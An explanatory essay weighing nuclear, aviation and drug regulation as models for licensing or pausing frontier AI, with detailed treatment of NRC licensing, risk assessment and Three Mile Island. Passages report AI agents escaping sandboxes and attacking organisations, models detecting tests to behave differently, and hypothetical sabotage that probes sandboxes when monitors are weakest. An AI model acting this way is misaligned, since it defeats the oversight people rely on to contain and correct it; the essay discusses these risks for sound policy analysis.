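# Nuclear reactors, aircraft and drugs as analogies for restricting generative AI

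## What the comparison claims and how to judge it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions after training on large amounts of data. A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and no US federal statute requires them to ask permission first. By contrast, nobody may build or run a nuclear reactor without a licence, and makers of aircraft and medicines need government approval before they sell a new type of plane or a new drug. People who want governments to license powerful AI, or to pause its development, cite these industries as proof that such control can work, while opponents cite them as examples of the cost and delay it causes.

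The argument grew louder in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computer systems with little supervision) attacked organisations without authorisation. The main federal response so far is an accord that six technology executives signed with President Donald Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, as largely voluntary. Some members of Congress want much stricter measures. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants both that ban and a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt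 AI Race Grow*. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before another warning shot.

The case for requiring permission in advance rests on the size of the possible harm. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues from company law that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume a firm can pay for damage afterwards, and that no firm can pay for a catastrophe of the kind AI developers themselves describe. It therefore calls for licensing, independent tests before deployment and a legal power to halt. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees. In an interview summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said that unsafe laboratories should shut, pointed to the civil and criminal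 liability that rogue agents may bring, and called worries about the pace of the whole field a distraction.

### Models, and the rules that could bind them

A model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images or code, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Computers repeat this step many times. Researchers call this computing work compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Developers can learn little about what the model can do by reading the file, so they find out mostly by running the model.

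Running a model means loading its weights onto suitable hardware and computing an answer. A developer that keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet can still change or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download this open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware can run it, alter it and pass it on.

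A rule could apply at any of these stages, and the older industries offer several kinds. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so a company may not operate a reactor at a given site without a licence. Certification is an authority's finding that a design meets stated technical standards, as with a new type of aircraft. Approval regulation licenses a product based on required experiments, such as the trials on patients that a drug maker must run before it can sell a drug. All three require an authority that knows what a good application looks like. A pause halts training or release for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. It does not require that knowledge, and it appeals largely to people who think nobody yet knows what a safe frontier model would look like on paper.

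The bills before Congress mix these ideas. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create licensing in the strict sense, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They compare it with two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

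The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, without requiring anyone to seek permission beforehand. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The bill responds to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. That breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written may well not cover the kind of event that prompted it.

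### When an analogy supports a rule

An argument from analogy has a simple skeleton, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. One thing resembles another in certain known respects; it has some further feature; so the other thing plausibly has that feature too. For reactors and AI it runs roughly like this:

1. Reactors and frontier models share some properties: both are complex, both could do great harm, and few organisations can build either.
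2. Governments license reactors, and severe reactor accidents are rare.
3. So if governments license frontier models, severe AI accidents will be rare.

Those lines don't explain why severe reactor accidents are rare. The reason may be licensing, but it may also be the operators' own habits, the physics of particular designs, or the small number of plants. If licensing is the reason, it worked because of particular facts about reactors, for instance that an inspector can visit the site and that a utility can hardly hide a power station. The inference extends to AI only if the properties AI shares with reactors are among those that made licensing work. Other resemblances, such as the fact that reactors and AI data centres both need a great deal of cooling, don't strengthen the case for licensing AI.

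Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, made this a formal condition in 1966, requiring that the known similarities be causally related to the feature the argument infers. According to the encyclopedia, her condition is too strict. Good analogies in mathematics involve no causes, and in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, without knowing of any causal link. Paul Bartha's later account is looser. It requires a clear connection, of whatever kind suits the subject, between the known similarities and the inferred one. It also requires that there be no critical disanalogy, meaning a difference in a feature on which that connection depends.

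In an argument about regulation, the connection has to be causal, because the conclusion is that a rule will bring about a result. Franklin could also test his conclusion, and he ended his list by calling for the experiment. A government cannot run the equivalent experiment, which would mean imposing licensing on one copy of the country and leaving another copy alone.

A closer match does not always make a better argument. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars somewhat more plausible. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for the ancient planet.

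The evidence needed also depends on what the speaker wants to prove. A modest resemblance between AI and reactors, aircraft or drugs is enough to show that licensing deserves serious consideration, but showing that it would work requires explaining why it worked in those fields and why the same causes would apply to AI. People arguing in public tend to offer the resemblance as if it were that explanation.

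As an example of the test, suppose somebody argues that AI developers should build containment because it has served reactors well. Most power reactors sit inside a containment building, a thick sealed shell, usually of steel and concrete. If the core overheats and the fuel melts, radioactive gases and particles have to get through the shell before they can hurt anyone outside. Containment works for reactors because the hazard is physical material in one known place.

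An AI model can meet that condition while its weights stay on a few machines with hardly any connection to the outside, because a wall around those machines also contains the hazard. Developers do build such enclosures, which they call sandboxes. Even then, the resemblance to a reactor is imperfect. *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, in The Straits Times, recounts that agents slipped out of their controlled spaces in the summer of 2026, and an agent with hacking skills can probe its enclosure for gaps in a way that molten fuel cannot. After an open-weight release, the model no longer meets the condition at all, because copies sit on machines that nobody has listed and there is no place to put the wall. The containment argument therefore has some force before release, mostly as a reason for stronger walls than a reactor needs, and none once the weights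 are public.

### Reactor, weapon and material

Someone who recommends treating AI "like nuclear" may mean at least three things: power reactors, nuclear weapons or fissile material. A power reactor can cause harm through an accident, which its operator wants to avoid, and a national regulator licenses and inspects the plant. Nuclear weapons are built to do harm, and deterrence and treaties between states restrain their owners. Governments worry that somebody might divert fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, from reactors to weapons, so inspectors count it.

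Physics separates civilian and military uses of nuclear technology up to a point. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons material around 90 per cent, so a power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, but the same enrichment machines can produce both. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian material into bombs, warns against drawing the line too firmly. She observes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where peaceful use ended, a boundary that states negotiated.

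Comparisons to nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons and nuclear material suggest different policies for AI. The reactor comparison suggests that developers should prove their systems safe. The weapon comparison suggests an agreement among rival states, and the material comparison suggests controlling whatever a dangerous model needs, such as advanced chips. Problems arise when an argument uses the fear associated with one comparison to justify the policy suggested by another.

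Röhrlich recalls that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named the creation of the IAEA as a precedent for regulating technology when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The agency publishes safety standards but licenses no reactors, so its record is evidence about counting nuclear material and provides little evidence about whether licensing makes a machine safe. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, but moves between weapons, materials and reactors within a few paragraphs. It includes weaponisation among the dangers and contrasts AI with fission, which requires rare materials. Its remedies include export controls, which suit materials, and safety cases, which suit reactors. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makrehchi adds that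 AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology and that treaties on the arms-control pattern may be too slow for it. But even if AI poses the danger of a weapon, the comparison does not yet give a reason to expect that the safety cases used for power stations will contain that danger.

Another mistake is to treat a claim about how an industry works as a claim about how the state should control it. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI, left the company in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that laboratories should operate with the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports. Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, turned this into a call for regulation. Robinson was writing about the company's safety culture and, as Tom's Hardware points out, did not discuss rules at all. L.A. Times' *There's precedent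 for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article by an adviser to the American reactor operators' own safety institute, deliberately separates one job of regulation, learning about new risks and spreading the lessons, from another, imposing binding rules with penalties. Nuclear history might support either one while leaving the other in doubt.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear comparison

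*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles, preprints and reports. Hatz found them by searching academic databases and the web, then following up reference lists. She included works whose main purpose was insight into AI risks or governance and that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendation for AI, or only argued for extending existing treaties to cover military AI.

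Hatz sorts the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology into four problem areas. The first is the technology's early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed plans for international control. The second is security strategy between rival powers, and the third is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is frequently both proposed as a model and criticised. Only the fourth, domestic safety regulation, deals mainly with power plants, alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Hatz calls this work relatively new and rather optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. Anyone who cites "the nuclear literature" in support of licensing AI is therefore citing work that is largely about bombs and diplomacy.

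The authors justify comparing AI to nuclear technology on the grounds that both are transformative, came from scientific breakthroughs, are strategically important, have civilian and military uses and, above all, could cause harm on a large scale. They also name several differences: AI is intangible software, it advances faster, it is hard to monitor, private companies lead it whereas states led early nuclear work, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks.

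Some of these differences depend on whether the author means nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Private ownership distinguishes AI from the weapons programmes but not from American power reactors, which companies own and run. The contrast over Hiroshima is also weaker than it looks. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up.

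Hatz's main finding is that these differences matter less than critics suppose, because authors use the analogy for purposes that do not need close similarity. They borrow concepts from it, as in one proposal that adapts mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate deters the other, into a standoff where rivals threaten each other's AI infrastructure. They draw warnings from it, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They also use it to widen the range of political options people can imagine, since statesmen once seriously considered handing a dangerous technology to an international body.

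Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and most of what Hatz defends is conceptual. "Reactors need licences, so frontier models should" is a prediction about what licensing would do, and nuclear history's value as a source of vocabulary is not evidence for it. Her finding therefore supports studying the precedent, but not copying the rules.

Even Hatz's more modest uses of the comparison need some care. The review contains two kinds of warning. One is that a successful nuclear policy will not work for AI because it relied on something AI lacks. This conclusion rests on a difference, so Hatz is right that it doesn't require similarity. The other, drawn from the Baruch Plan, is that a failed policy would fail again, a prediction that holds only if the cause of the failure is present again. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. According to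 the Stanford Encyclopedia, nineteenth-century physicists spent years treating the light from atoms as though it came from tuning forks and looking for the patterns that tuning forks would make. Quantum theory eventually showed that the explanation was entirely different.

### Five questions for each industry

If a rule worked because of particular properties, the useful thing is to ask about those properties directly. Five come up again and again in the control of reactors, aircraft and drugs:

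- Where is the hazard? A shell, a fence or an inspector's visit needs a site.
- Can an authority count the inputs? Uranium is radioactive, which helps detection. Chips are physical objects too, but some of the works Hatz reviews concede that they are harder to find.
- Can anyone test it before use? Robinson warns, in the account in The Straits Times, that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in deployment. An aircraft wing on a test rig has no such ability.
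- Can its maker recall it? An aviation authority can ground a fleet, and a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. Nobody can switch off a file that strangers have downloaded.
- What does a copy cost? A thief who steals the drawings of a reactor still has to build one, whereas a thief who steals model weights already has the model.

How closely a generative AI model resembles a reactor can change over time. While the model runs only on its developer's servers, it has a location and an off switch, which make it somewhat like a reactor. It loses both if someone publishes or steals its weights.

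## The licensed nuclear reactor

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will be safe. It must do this before building the plant, again before starting the reactor, and for as long as the plant runs. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of the public, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and has no numerical threshold.

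### From application to operating licence

Almost all American plants came through a two-step process, with a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the sequence:

1. The company files a Safety Analysis Report. This contains the design, data on the site, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the features that should prevent them or limit their effects.
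2. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, hold a public meeting near the site, and compare the design with the regulations. They look at earthquakes, flooding, the surrounding population, the company's technical competence and the emergency plans, and publish their findings.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert group, makes its own review and reports to the commissioners.
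4. The NRC holds a public hearing, which the Act requires before a construction permit. Opponents can petition to take part as full parties.
5. The company builds the plant. Before running it, the company files a final report with the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures, and the staff and the committee review the plant again.

Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a single combined licence to build and operate a plant. The company still cannot operate the plant until the NRC verifies that it has completed the required inspections and tests and met criteria set in advance. A reactor maker can have a standard design certified for 15 years. During that time the NRC may change the design only if the design broke the rules in force when it was certified or if the change is needed for adequate protection.

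The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2235*, binds the agency as well as the applicant. The Commission "shall" issue an operating licence once it finds that the plant conforms to the application and the rules, provided it sees no good cause to refuse. An applicant therefore knows roughly what it has to show to get the licence.

Many of these procedures are changing. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set deadlines for licensing decisions, which Power Magazine gives as 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for the continued operation of an existing one. Part 53, an optional new licensing route that relies more on risk analysis, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026)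 loosened the procedure for hearings that the agency must hold even when nobody objects. Contested cases announced from 3 December 2026 will follow one of three new hearing tracks with strict completion dates, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC is also limiting its advisory committee to the reviews that the NRC thinks the statute requires. This rule will take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). In July the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader rewrite that would let applicants replace more of the fixed requirements with risk analysis.

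Another new rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have authorised. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, opponents feared that this would bypass independent civilian oversight, and the NRC answered that it would still review every application itself. Those reviews require capable staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". People who cite the NRC as a model for AI are usually thinking of the agency as it was before these changes.

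### Inspection and the power to shut down

NRC inspectors visit a plant throughout its life. When they find a fault, staff use a risk model of that plant to judge how serious it is, and the agency inspects the plant more closely when problems are more serious. The NRC issued 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

A reactor's licence limits how long important equipment may stay out of service, and a licensee that cannot repair the equipment in time generally has to shut the reactor down. The NRC can also order a licence suspended, immediately if safety requires it. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

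The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but it may not do so in time. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until February. After the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The agency later adopted a formal process for documenting such decisions, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

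### Defence in depth and the safety case

Reactor designers assume that any single safeguard may fail. The NRC's *Defense in depth* therefore calls for several independent and redundant layers, so that safety never depends on one alone. Some layers are physical barriers, including the metal tubes that hold the fuel, the steel vessel that holds the core, and the containment building that surrounds both. Others are systems that cool the core when normal cooling stops, backed up by trained operators and emergency plans.

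Adding layers helps only under certain conditions. An NRC blog post (2016) explains redundancy as having a spare, such as a second pump. Independence means that whatever disables one pump leaves the other working, so two pumps on the same power cable are not independent. Engineers also want diversity, such as one electric pump and one steam-driven pump, because identical machines tend to share faults.

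A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument. The term comes mainly from British practice. A developer states a claim, such as "the core will stay cool if the grid fails", breaks it into smaller claims about generators, batteries and operators, and attaches evidence to each, such as the generators' test records. A reviewer can then challenge any step. In the United States, the Safety Analysis Report serves much the same purpose, but applicants mostly show that they meet detailed requirements written by the regulator. British operators have more freedom in how they make their case and more responsibility for making it convincing.

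### How engineers estimate the risk of core damage

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a system that rarely fails will fail. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts begin with a disturbance, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often it happens. They draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system that should respond. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would disable it. They multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for all the paths that end with a damaged core. The total is the core damage frequency, the average number of such accidents per reactor per year of operation.

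As an invented example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two pumps can then keep the core cool. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, so a broken pipe leads to core damage once in 10 million years. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a single cause, such as a flooded room, disables both pumps. Core damage then occurs roughly once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often. Nearly all the risk now comes from the shared cause, so adding a third pump in the same room would barely help.

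The method has changed what regulators worry about. The first full study of this kind, which the NRC published in 1975, found that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large break designers had planned for. It also drew attention to human error and to shared causes of failure. Later studies pointed to the danger of a plant losing all its alternating-current power. In 1988, before any American plant had melted down from this cause, the NRC required plants to be able to survive such a loss for a set time.

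### The benchmark against the record

Under the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden death that people living near a plant already face. A similar goal covers cancer deaths. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the agency uses core damage frequency instead. The usual benchmark is one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. This is guidance, because the NRC does not decide on a licence from a risk figure alone.

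The world has about 440 power reactors. If each met the benchmark exactly, there would be 440 ÷ 10,000 = 0.044 accidents a year, or one every 23 years. The table shows the same calculation for other rates that Siu and colleagues report, some from risk assessments and others from counts of accidents up to shortly after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

| Basis of the rate | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years | Expected interval for 440 reactors |
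|---|---|---|
| Average risk assessment for US plants | 0.5 | 45 years |
| Benchmark | 1 | 23 years |
| Three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 2 | 11 years |
| Six reactors: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima | 4 | 6 years |
| Eleven reactors, including early and experimental ones | 8 | 3 years |

The record looks worse than the benchmark, but how much worse depends on how one counts. The count of six reactors covers about 15,400 reactor-years, in which reactors meeting the benchmark would be expected to have about 1.5 accidents. If accidents happen independently, the chance of six or more at that rate is only about one in 200. But a single tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors, and if they count as one accident, the total is four. The chance of four or more is about one in 14. Stopping the count just after a disaster also exaggerates the rate.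 Adding the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since then, with no further core damage, raises the chance of four or more to about one in six. The record gives some reason to doubt that the world's reactors have met the benchmark, but doesn't prove that they have missed it.

Siu and colleagues consider such counts too coarse to base regulatory decisions on. A simple average treats all reactors as alike, although Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones and operators everywhere changed their plants after each accident. They prefer risk assessments of individual plants, which put the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 0.5 per cent a year. They still see some use in the counts, because a large gap between the two kinds of estimate can prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

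Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in these assessments can span orders of magnitude and that published ranges typically leave out ageing and deliberate attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had earlier complained that the studies ignored the spent fuel stored at plants and that the NRC set no minimum standard for the calculations. The NRC has since issued guidance on what makes an assessment acceptable, which addresses part of the complaint. Still, the calculations can be compared with thousands of reactor-years of experience, and they seem to be wrong by a factor of several at most for the world's reactors taken together. Some estimates for the newest designs are as low as one accident in 25 million reactor-years, which is too rare for any operating record to confirm.

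### The proposals for AI

In his Senate testimony in May 2023, Sam Altman drew a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency and also proposed a new American agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also asked for independent audits and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. The proposed agency would broadly resemble the NRC. Critics suspected that a company already in the lead would benefit from a licence that newcomers could not afford. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

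Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have some means of enforcing compliance. One such means was licensing, which they noted is common in safety-critical industries, including power generation and aviation. They warned, however, that it could burden innovation and that companies might capture the regulator. They also argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed until after release. That is a good reason to want oversight, but it also makes a licence harder to grant sensibly, because reviewers of a frontier model lack the list of possible failures that NRC reviewers have for a reactor.

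Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further, arguing that developers, not the public, should have to prove that the chance of disaster is as low as society demands of a nuclear plant. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, turns this principle into a procedure. A regulator would set maximum acceptable levels for certain risks, and a developer would have to present positive evidence that its risks stay below them, not just a report that testers found nothing wrong. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings and the way it was trained, as well as from the company's security, safety culture and emergency planning.

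Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks that people debating AI invoke the fear of nuclear disaster but neglect nuclear safety engineering. In her 2023 *Time* essay, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, she argued that companies that compare AI to nuclear technology should accept nuclear safety standards for the harm their systems do now, instead of using the comparison only when discussing human extinction.

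Her proposal fits the method better in one respect. Nuclear engineers analyse a particular plant at a particular site, and one can do the same for a model that summarises patients' records in a hospital. The uses are known, the errors are frequent enough to count, and the hospital can check the estimate against experience within months. This is much harder for a general-purpose model that anyone can use for anything. Still, engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for disasters too rare to count, so rarity does not justify leaving a catastrophe out of the analysis.

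### Where a failure rate for AI would come from

Russell's demand can be met only if somebody can produce the figure. One way is to run the whole machine many times and count failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a reactor meets the benchmark this way would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, more than the world has accumulated. Reactor engineers therefore calculate the rate from data on the reactor's parts. They know the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators because these have failed often enough, and they use the physics of heat and water to work out what happens to the core when those parts stop working.

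A trained network's weights are not components with separate jobs and known failure rates, and no theory lets anyone predict from them what the model will do with a new input. Researchers have found structures inside models that correspond to particular concepts, but these findings fall far short of a full list of a model's parts and what each one does.

Testing the whole machine is easier for AI than for reactors, because a developer can run as many copies as it can pay for. Suppose a model completes a million test tasks without doing anything dangerous. The developer can then claim a rate of dangerous acts below three in a million. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that rate still allows up to three dangerous acts a day. Even this weak claim holds only if the test tasks are interchangeable with real ones. The worldwide reactor statistics are unreliable because reactors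 don't meet the same condition. Customers will think of tasks that the testers didn't, some will try to make the model misbehave, and, as David Robinson warns, models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. The developer also needs a new set of tests for the next version.

A more promising idea is to divide the system around the model into parts and estimate how often each fails. Suppose the model attempts sabotage in one task out of 10,000, a monitoring program misses one attempt in 100, and the sandbox fails to contain one in 100 of those. Multiplying these rates gives one success in 100 million tasks. As with the two pumps, the calculation is only valid if the failures are independent. A flood disables both pumps by accident, but a capable model might deliberately look for a hole in the sandbox when the monitor is weakest. The escapes of summer 2026 suggest that sandboxes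 have such holes.

Risk figures for core damage at nuclear plants typically leave out sabotage, perhaps because nobody has a reliable failure rate for an intelligent opponent. Plants prepare for attack in other ways, including exercises in which a mock force tries to get past the guards. If an AI model may work against its own safeguards, those exercises are probably a better guide to testing it than calculations of how often pumps fail.

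### Whether no figure should mean no licence

Supporters of Russell's position can accept all of this and still argue that not knowing the risk is itself a reason for refusal. If a company applied to build a reactor and said that nobody could estimate the chance of a meltdown, the NRC would not treat this as a reason to approve it. On this view, AI developers who find the standard impossible to meet should do more research before they build.

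A reactor company that demonstrates what the rules require is entitled to a licence. If no AI developer can do the same, and no regulator can describe what an adequate demonstration would look like, the authority can only refuse, and the licensing rule is in effect a ban. People who want a ban or a pause may welcome that, but they should argue for it openly, because a legislator who votes for licensing probably expects somebody to get a licence.

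The history of reactors weakens the strict version of the rule. American companies were running commercial reactors by about 1960. The first full risk assessment came in 1975 and the NRC's safety goals in 1986. By then, the agency and its predecessor had licensed most of today's American plants. Early regulators had no failure rate for a whole reactor and relied instead on large safety margins, strong containment, distance from cities, and a list of accidents that each design had to withstand. A country can therefore license a dangerous machine without an overall risk figure, as the United States did with the reactors that Russell holds up as the standard.

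This history is less reassuring for AI developers than it may seem. The early regulators could do without the number because they understood the physics of the worst accident well enough to design a building to contain it. A comparable rule for AI would have to rest on limits that do not depend on predicting the model's behavior: denying it access to certain systems, requiring a person to approve certain actions, and not releasing its weights. An authority could license a model under such conditions today, but it would be approving the restrictions more than the model itself. A company that wants to sell a general-purpose agent would find them expensive, and whether they amount to a ban depends on how much of the product it could still offer.

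The length of the review would be another problem. The US government now considers 18 months fast for a decision on a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier model can be out of date by then. The NRC assesses changes to existing plants by calculating how much each change alters the core damage frequency. This difference is more reliable than the estimated frequency before or after the change, because many of the same errors affect both estimates. An AI regulator could similarly compare each new version of a model with the last on the same tests, but it would miss a new kind of danger that the tests did not cover.

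### AI safety cases by 2026

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for AI, which require less than a full risk assessment. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues group the possible arguments by what would make a model safe. A developer might show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it is able to. For much more powerful systems, they add, a developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

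The argument from inability is the easiest to make. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for using it to argue that a model cannot give attackers significant help with hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could help, picks test tasks to represent each, and argues that a model that fails the tests could not give significant help in the real world. The argument weakens as models improve and fails once a model passes the tests.

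After that, developers need the argument from control. Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched such an argument in 2025 for a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company. As in a mock attack on a power station, a team of testers makes the agent try to smuggle data out, and the developer measures how often the safeguards catch it. The conclusion holds only if the testers drew out the model's best attempts, the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and the developer allows a generous margin when estimating the risk.

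Companies have also tried the exercise on real models. In 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developers, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Reviewers can challenge the report's argument, as they should be able to with a safety case. But the conclusion is a qualitative judgement that isn't based on a measured failure rate, and Anthropic both chose the standard and decided that the model met it.

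Europe has moved some way towards outside scrutiny. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send regulators a report explaining why the risks of their most capable models are acceptable. They do not need a licence before releasing those models.

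## Three Mile Island and peer review among reactor operators

On 28 March 1979 a reactor licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly melted down at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but the companies running the other American reactors concluded that one badly run plant could put them all out of business. By the end of the year they had founded an organisation to inspect one another. Several writers now want AI developers to set up a similar one.

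### How the core came to melt

The trouble began with an ordinary breakdown. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes what followed:

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. The core still gave off heat, because the products of fission go on decaying after the chain reaction ends.
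2. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.
3. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed.
4. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, because the vessel was normally full. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was high.
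5. Worried that the pressuriser would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. The loss of pressure also made the main coolant pumps vibrate, so they switched those off.
6. The water fell below the top of the core, which overheated.

More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. The roughly two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

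The industry could have foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

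### Whether such accidents can be prevented

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought that investigators put too much blame on the operators, who had acted reasonably given their readings. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified technologies by two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. It has tight coupling when one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack in between. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people there usually have weeks to sort out a problem.

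Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however careful the staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices help less than one would expect, since each is another part that can fail or mislead. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Perrow also thought that no style of management suits such systems. Operators need freedom to improvise because the situation is unfamiliar, and strict procedures because there is no time to recover from a mistake. He advised abandoning nuclear power.

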